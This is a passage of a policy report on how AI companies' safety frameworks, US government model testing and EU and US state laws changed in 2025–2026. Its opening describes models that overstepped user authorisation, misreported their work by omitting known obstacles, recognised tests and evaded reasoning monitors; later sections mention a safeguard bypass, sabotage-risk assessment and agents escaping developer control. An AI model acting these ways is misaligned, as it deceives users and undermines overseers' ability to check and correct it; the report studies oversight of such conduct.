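OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users what it had done. OpenAI was raising money and competing closely with Anthropic at the time, so this is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even under commercial pressure.

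Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model behaved about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 lacking in honest reporting, among other things. The published highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1, so they don't establish whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI changed it.

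In November, just before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Neither company has stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes their measures as specific delays, although staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models may never reach the public.

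### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The nonprofit SaferAI has compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and scored commitments worded "we may" lower than those worded "we will". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the results.

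The criteria fall into four areas, and a company's overall score is the average of its four area scores. Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, so

$$\frac{26 + 21 + 41 + 49}{4} \approx 34\%.$$

OpenAI had the second-highest score, 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company score on each criterion would get 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

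The study measures what companies write down, so a company can score well for having thresholds even if they are far too high, while a careful company with a thin document scores badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their text and tables give slightly different governance scores for several companies (G42's is 42% in one place and 38% in another), so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still included the pledge to pause that the company later dropped.

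Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues lowered some of their scores as a result.

| Framework and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, safety arguments after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
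| Google DeepMind, rivals | No provision | Can weigh added risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment |
| xAI, outside tests of safeguards | A commitment to them | No commitment; outside testers "may" see unredacted publications |
| xAI, telling law enforcement | "immediately" | "may notify" |

The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. Some may have altered only the public text, but an outsider can't tell without stated reasons. They contrast these changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with a long public explanation.

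xAI also let a model through against its own number. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule didn't apply to coding models.

### Competition or politics?

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their changes by citing rivals or what they had learned about testing, and neither cited a government demand. Commercial competition is therefore better documented as a cause than political pressure. OpenAI's clause explicitly depends on what another developer releases, and Anthropic's remaining promises depend on how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are.

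Competition does more damage to a safety pledge when no law binds all developers. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best solution would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, possibly through national regulation. A government that decides against such rules makes a lone pledge harder to keep, even if it never asks a company to drop the pledge. The public record doesn't show how much of the responsibility lies with rivals and how much with the lack of a law.

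Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the US Defense Department when it published version 3.0. thezvi reports that Amodei counts the dispute among the costly stands the company has taken. The dates alone are not evidence that the dispute influenced the policy, and giving up a safety pledge would have been an unlikely way to settle a disagreement about military use.

Enforcing a framework by law can also weaken it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed the bill that created these fines. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding protections. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling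 Policy, which is voluntary, so it can change them with less legal risk.

### When the science is young

Early thresholds for AI were guesses, and some were bound to be too strict, so refusing to relax any of them would preserve those mistakes. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company missed that interval once, by three days, and in October 2024 extended it to six months because the short interval had led to rushed tests. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger protections when a model showed an early level of ability to survive and copy itself, having concluded that this level was too low to need them. Both changes relaxed the policy, but Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline and explained what it had learned.

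The February 2026 rewrite is harder to assess. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't avoiding the threshold's reporting requirement. But the rewrite weakened the consequences of crossing Anthropic's thresholds while the company was becoming less able to show that its models were below them.

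Karnofsky defends that timing. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. A ruinous penalty can bias the test that triggers it, and if the pressure was as strong as he says, the old pledge gave less protection than it seemed to. But the same reasoning would excuse weakening any rule just as it starts to bind, so it needs stronger support than the word of the company that benefits.

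More notice of changes would help outsiders judge such cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Some revisions only clarified the wording, and one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews, but others changed the thresholds. The company promises to log every change, but under version 3.0 it can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it.

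## How has politics shaped the US government's testing of AI models?

No US federal law requires an AI model to pass a test before its release. The government tests models through voluntary agreements with the companies, so a president can change them without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so several times in 2026, and not always in the industry's favour. On 2 June he signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Ten days later his administration used export controls against a model already on the market.

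### The cancelled signing

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. His officials argued that such rules held American companies back. That position became harder to maintain in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it first to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

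The White House planned to announce an executive order on 21 May. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes the draft based on unnamed sources. Under the draft, the government could study a new model for 90 days before its public release if the developer agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, would run classified tests. Security testers in fields such as finance and healthcare would also get early access.

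Trump postponed the order a few hours before the announcement. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it could hurt American companies in their competition with China.

The rest of the story comes from unnamed sources, who told Semafor that xAI chief Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing. Musk denied it and Meta gave its own account of the timing, so it's uncertain how much Musk or Zuckerberg contributed. The evidence of Sacks's influence is stronger, because Trump had originally put him in charge of AI policy and Sacks publicly welcomed the cuts when the final order came out.

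The industry was also divided. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI had supported the order. OpenAI already let the government test its models, so a formal scheme would have been less of a burden on it than on a company that did not.

Officials kept working on the text. In a later lawsuit, the government had to list the records it was withholding, including a seven-page draft order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article by the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, notes that this draft includes a discussion of legal authority between Cairncross's office and government lawyers.

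### What the signed order allows

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register published the final text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the draft is known only from the sources' descriptions.

| | May draft, from unnamed sources | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | 90 days before public release | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
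| Licensing | No new licensing regime | A clause stating that the section authorises none |
| NSA's role | Classified evaluations | Its director decides which models are covered |

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* treats the change from 90 days to 30 as a clear weakening. Sacks called it "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying a release.

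The cut is probably smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different events. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to its trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, the government has the model for 60 days before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days would also be within the order.

The government can even catch a greater number of dangerous models with a shorter testing period if more developers then take part. Suppose testers need 30 days on average to find a model's most dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would miss it about 37% of the time in a 30-day test and 5% of the time in a 90-day test. If the longer period led developers to withhold more than about a third of the models they would otherwise submit, the government would find fewer dangerous abilities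 overall. Losses on that scale are plausible because 90 days is a long wait in such a close race.

### Classified benchmarks

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a term it leaves for officials to define. Government agencies have to build a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability and choose the score at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director then decides whether each model is covered, after consulting other officials.

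This threshold determines which models the government may ask to examine early, not which ones may be released, and the order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Earlier federal policy relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. A hacking test measures the danger more directly, but only officials know what is in the benchmark, whereas a developer can calculate how much computation it used.

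There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also means that officials could exempt a whole generation of models, by raising the threshold or making the tasks harder, without changing any public text. They could also make the threshold stricter without outsiders noticing.

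The order's text only partly supports CyberScoop's report that companies gained significant influence over which models are covered. Developers help design the framework, can ask whether their model is covered, and may see the government's assessments "as appropriate". The NSA's director still makes the decision, and the order names no company that the director must consult, so a developer's main power is that it can refuse to take part.

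Sacks said officials had agreed that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to incremental new versions. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, large gains could build up without the order ever applying. Suppose a step change means solving 20 more of 100 hacking tasks, and each version solves 8 more than the one before. No version would qualify, although the third would solve 24 more than the last model the government had examined. The order calls for a fixed threshold, which would avoid this problem.

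The order also applies only to hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that developers may decline to join, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money.

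Even so, the order gave the government more than its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided access to new models but left out other frontier developers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, praised the NSA's role but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled" a year earlier. He and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that officials might use the scheme to put political pressure on companies.

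### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide because of an export-control directive issued over a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. Export controls restrict what a company may supply to other countries or to foreign nationals. They don't normally prevent sales to Americans, but a company that can't reliably identify its foreign users may have to cut off everyone.

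The new order left the government free to block a model by means other than the testing scheme. Its clause on licensing applies only to the section on testing, and a later provision preserves departments' existing legal powers. Trump had therefore promised only that the testing scheme would not become a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show officials a model if those officials could then take it off the market.

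The main objection to the directive is that no release could meet the standard it implied. If one known way round the safeguards is enough to withdraw a model, the safeguards have to block every attempt. Suppose they fail independently with probability $q$ each time someone tries to get dangerous help. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If safeguards block 99.99% of attempts and there are 100,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. For a 95% chance that none succeeds, the safeguards could fail only about once in two million attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its safeguards were this reliable, the developer would have to run nearly six million tests without a failure. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's pre-release tests.

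The objection is convincing against a rule of zero failures, but it doesn't rule out government action over a single failure. Some tricks extract one minor piece of help, while others disable most of a model's defences and work for anyone who copies them. The independence assumption understates the risk from the second kind, because thousands of attackers can use one person's discovery. A usable standard would account for how much dangerous help a trick unlocks, how much skill it requires, and how quickly the developer can block it. By that standard, withdrawing a model for a few days could be justified.

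Access to Fable has since returned, but the next developer has little guidance. In September, it was still unclear what standards the government expected companies to meet, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Without a published standard, it's also hard to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already in its dispute with the Defense Department, and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* mentions Trump's attempt to blacklist the company. The security explanation is at least as plausible, since Cairncross and Bessent had been pressing for more attention to such risks before Fable came out. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secret criteria can lead people to suspect favouritism when the government approves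 a model and unfairness when it blocks one.

### Seven pages that nobody will publish

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, the day officials met the companies to discuss the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it.

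Even the leading developers seem to have known little about the final version. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites unnamed sources who said that those three and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of the meeting. Both accounts can be true if officials revised the draft after the companies commented. Smaller developers were worse off, because they might have to decide whether to join a scheme without having read its rules.

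Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without legal authority, which companies may release models and which customers get them. The group wants frontier models tested, but in a way the public can check.

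The government first released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy a list of 30 more records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld them despite an agreement with the group in September. The government does not seem to have released the framework since.

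According to Bot Mutiny, the list of records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails. The messages name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already approving early users more than a month before it finished the framework. Bot Mutiny reports that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Apparently the companies propose partners and the government approves them, which partly supports Protect Democracy's claim about customers.

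The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. That month, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. TechRadar quoted a White House spokesperson defending the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Yet the government now withholds the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Either some of the text is classified or the exemption doesn't apply, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on which is true.

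Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more sympathetic. Its columnist accepts that nobody would tolerate secret tests for medicines or cars, but thinks the government has little to hide because the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. He thinks the scheme mainly gives the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

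That justifies secrecy about what a model can do, but it is a weaker reason to hide the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or what happens afterwards. The government could publish those rules and keep the details of a model's capabilities secret, much as bar examiners publish the pass mark but not next year's questions.

The only well-known case doesn't show what the review can achieve. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". Astra was released in September despite its Critical rating. The reviewers may have been satisfied with its safeguards, or may have had no power to object. CBS News points out that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.

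### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Until June 2026 the public could read some of the government's findings about AI models, which came from a unit in the Commerce Department that Biden established in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

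The change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI kept the job of testing models for risks in hacking, biology and chemistry, and gained more work on foreign models. Its standards had always been voluntary. A more direct intervention came before the renaming, when staff were told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the models they tested, according to a *Wired* report cited by Capacity Media. Such an instruction changes what counts as a good result without changing any threshold.

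CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. This second renaming probably had little to do with testing, since Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the same change at the Defense Department, where programmes continued as before.

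The loss of its directors did the unit more damage. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of the unit's parent institute has filled in since.

In June the same newspaper reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order. The unit continued to test models internally. Officials had also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The account of these instructions comes from anonymous sources, but the unit did then stop publishing, which is consistent with it. By August members of Congress were asking why the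 publications had stopped.

The best-documented pressure on CAISI came from government officials competing for control of testing. OpenAI, one of the companies the unit tested, was among CAISI's defenders and asked policymakers to give the unit more money and responsibility. Sacks was more worried about delay and warned that too much testing by any agency could slow innovation.

In October an anonymous White House official told The Information that three of the unit's senior staff would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office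 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but outsiders would struggle to find such evidence while the unit publishes nothing.

Others think the move could help. CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director to argue for more. Staff who work beside the president's advisers may find it easier to get money and to have a warning taken seriously before a model is released, whereas the Commerce Department could ignore the same warning from a more independent unit.

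This is a fair argument about influence, but it doesn't explain why the unit had to stop publishing. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government and still publishes its findings. Publishing gives testers some protection from their superiors, as it did in 2020 when the Food and Drug Administration published its two-month vaccine rule. If CAISI's staff now found a dangerous model and their superiors disagreed, the staff would have no comparable way to make their criteria public.

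### The White House Accord

In September, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, Trump turned to what he called "tremendous self-policing". At the end of the month, he signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which appears as SpaceX on the White House's later list). The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

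Each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, have an independent committee supervise that team, and work with independent outside auditors. Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It has no legal force, but the White House was considering binding rules at the time (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

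Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.
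- Also by 31 January, it "will aim to" have a committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Accord therefore leaves the pass standard to the companies. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the company can make those rules easy to follow. The auditors are also scheduled to start a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts, but the announced schedule doesn't require it. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it can replace one it finds too strict.

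The Accord is still an improvement for some signatories. xAI, which dropped its commitment to outside safeguard tests in 2025, has agreed to an outside auditor. OpenAI already had outside assessors by November, so it may have to change less. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would check that signatories keep their promises.

### Moving AI policy into the security agencies

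On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, and its main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton in charge frames model safety as a security matter to be decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The security agencies have expertise in hacking that the Commerce Department lacks, but they are used to working without publishing their reasons. The testing scheme had already become secretive before Clayton's appointment.

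The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force. Federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, before they open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. The law firm Bracewell describes the arrangement in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Such coordination can stop two offices from pursuing the same case. The June order had directed the department to prioritize crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers.

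The task force must also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", and its chairs are the Attorney General or people he chooses. If prosecutors considered charging a developer over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, political appointees who also advise on such laws could therefore hear of the case before a court did.

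## What have lobbying and legislation done to AI testing duties?

The White House has kept its testing scheme voluntary, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to assess their systems. Lawmakers or governors delayed or dropped some of the duties in the EU, California and New York, while Illinois added an annual audit.

Companies lobbied on all these laws, but that doesn't prove their lobbying caused any particular change. The best evidence is a record of a company or trade group asking for a change that lawmakers then made. New wording that suits an interested party is weaker evidence if nobody can trace it to a request, and timing alone is weaker still. Even when there is a documented request, lawmakers might have made the change anyway.

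### A certificate that most companies award themselves

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone programs for uses such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. Others are parts of products, such as medical devices and machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, has to carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The company has to manage the risks, check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It documents all this, signs a declaration that the system complies, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. For most stand-alone systems, the company does the whole assessment itself. Independent bodies approved by national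 governments check some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval before the Act.

The EU AI Act uses the word "appropriate" without setting a passing score, and relies on technical standards to fill in the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what a system must do to pass. They work through CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations made up of national standards bodies, and many of them work for companies that will have to comply.

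The European Commission wanted the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed the date. Committees from many countries had to reach consensus in a young field. They also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards, which mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, because the Act deals with risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

### Sixteen more months

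In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Their best argument was that nobody can prepare for a test before the standard exists. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that week, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

The result was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Council had given its final approval only on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date. Duties for AI inside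 regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than those two dates. The final law instead sets what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a fixed timeline. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and no official can quietly postpone them. But the duties won't begin sooner if the standards arrive early, and if the standards are late again, the industry can make the same argument in 2027.

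Civil-society groups objected that people would spend longer without protection from faulty systems that affect their jobs, schooling or benefits. The delay also has a permanent effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the assessment, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this exemption.

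Besides relaxing some rules, the Omnibus added two prohibitions, on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists a duty with the same date for older systems that generate text, images, sound or video. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

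Lobbying probably helped to bring about the delay, though it's hard to say that it was decisive. In a documented request, the companies asked the Commission for a two-year delay. The Commission refused and later changed its mind, but the companies got a shorter delay than they had asked for. The missing standards would also have been a problem even if no company had written a letter.

### What disappeared from the code of practice

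Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate duties under the AI Act that began in August 2025. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Experts appointed by the Commission published three drafts of the code, starting in November 2024, and the final version in July 2025.

The early drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made a legal duty optional. Companies had complained that the drafts went further than the Act, but that complaint was general, and little besides the timing suggests that it led to this change.

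Lobbying over outside testing is better documented. Google's head of global affairs publicly criticised the code in February 2025, partly because it required third-party testing. The final code kept outside evaluators but lets a developer do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. These exceptions look like a partial concession to that criticism. The second also has a practical basis, since few organisations can test a frontier model, but it leaves developers with little reason to help such organisations grow.

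In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the code. The third draft was already out by then, so the letter can't have caused the change on discrimination.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't approve models before their release, so it can only act on a dangerous one afterwards. Still, no US state has taken as much power over a frontier model.

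### California drops the audit

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, was much stricter than the law the state has now. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very expensive models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

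In July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener's amendments in August largely did both. Anthropic's letter is the clearest documented request in this account, and it came from a developer that presents itself as friendly to regulation. The company then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

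California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Opponents are documented as having asked for a veto, but the weakness Newsom cited was real, and a stricter law could have fixed it.

Newsom then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which supported third-party evaluation. An amended version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. The version that became law in September 2025 did not include this requirement.

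The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis of a later bill, shows that at least four other California bills had also included compulsory AI audits. As of July 2026, none of those audit requirements had become law. The committee's staff found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The groups argued that auditors need recognised credentials, legal accountability and common standards, and that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent".

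The letter's objection had merit. An audit by someone with no agreed method could give false comfort, much as Newsom feared SB 1047 would. But the objection becomes circular if it continues for long, because few people will train as AI auditors while nobody has to hire one. The letter is also weak evidence about SB 53, since it opposed a different bill. For SB 53, the evidence shows only a documented objection to audits in general and the later removal of the bill's audit requirement.

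### New York loses its release ban

New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 text prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended Act closely follows California's SB 53. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but drops the prohibition on release. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

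New York had already dropped an annual audit requirement from its RAISE Act. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues mentioned New York and Illinois as states considering one, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the final act has none.

The prohibition would have come closer than anything else in these state laws to a pass standard with consequences, but it was vague. A developer would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would probably have challenged that judgement only after something went wrong. Hochul could also argue that developers can comply more easily when two large states have the same rules.

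Technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied Hochul to veto or soften New York's bill, but she took the new text from California's statute, not from anyone's letter. If lobbying removed the audit requirement from the California bill, it also indirectly shaped New York's law, because Hochul copied the version without it.

### Illinois asks for an auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely tracks those of California and New York but restores the outside audit. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

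The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The statute requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't set up a body to test or accredit auditors. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

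The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly means having a safety framework that covers the required topics and following it. The developer still sets its own capability thresholds. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one, publish its justification a few weeks later, and still get a clean audit. The publication requirement would still add some transparency, since SaferAI could find no published justification for several of the changes it studied.

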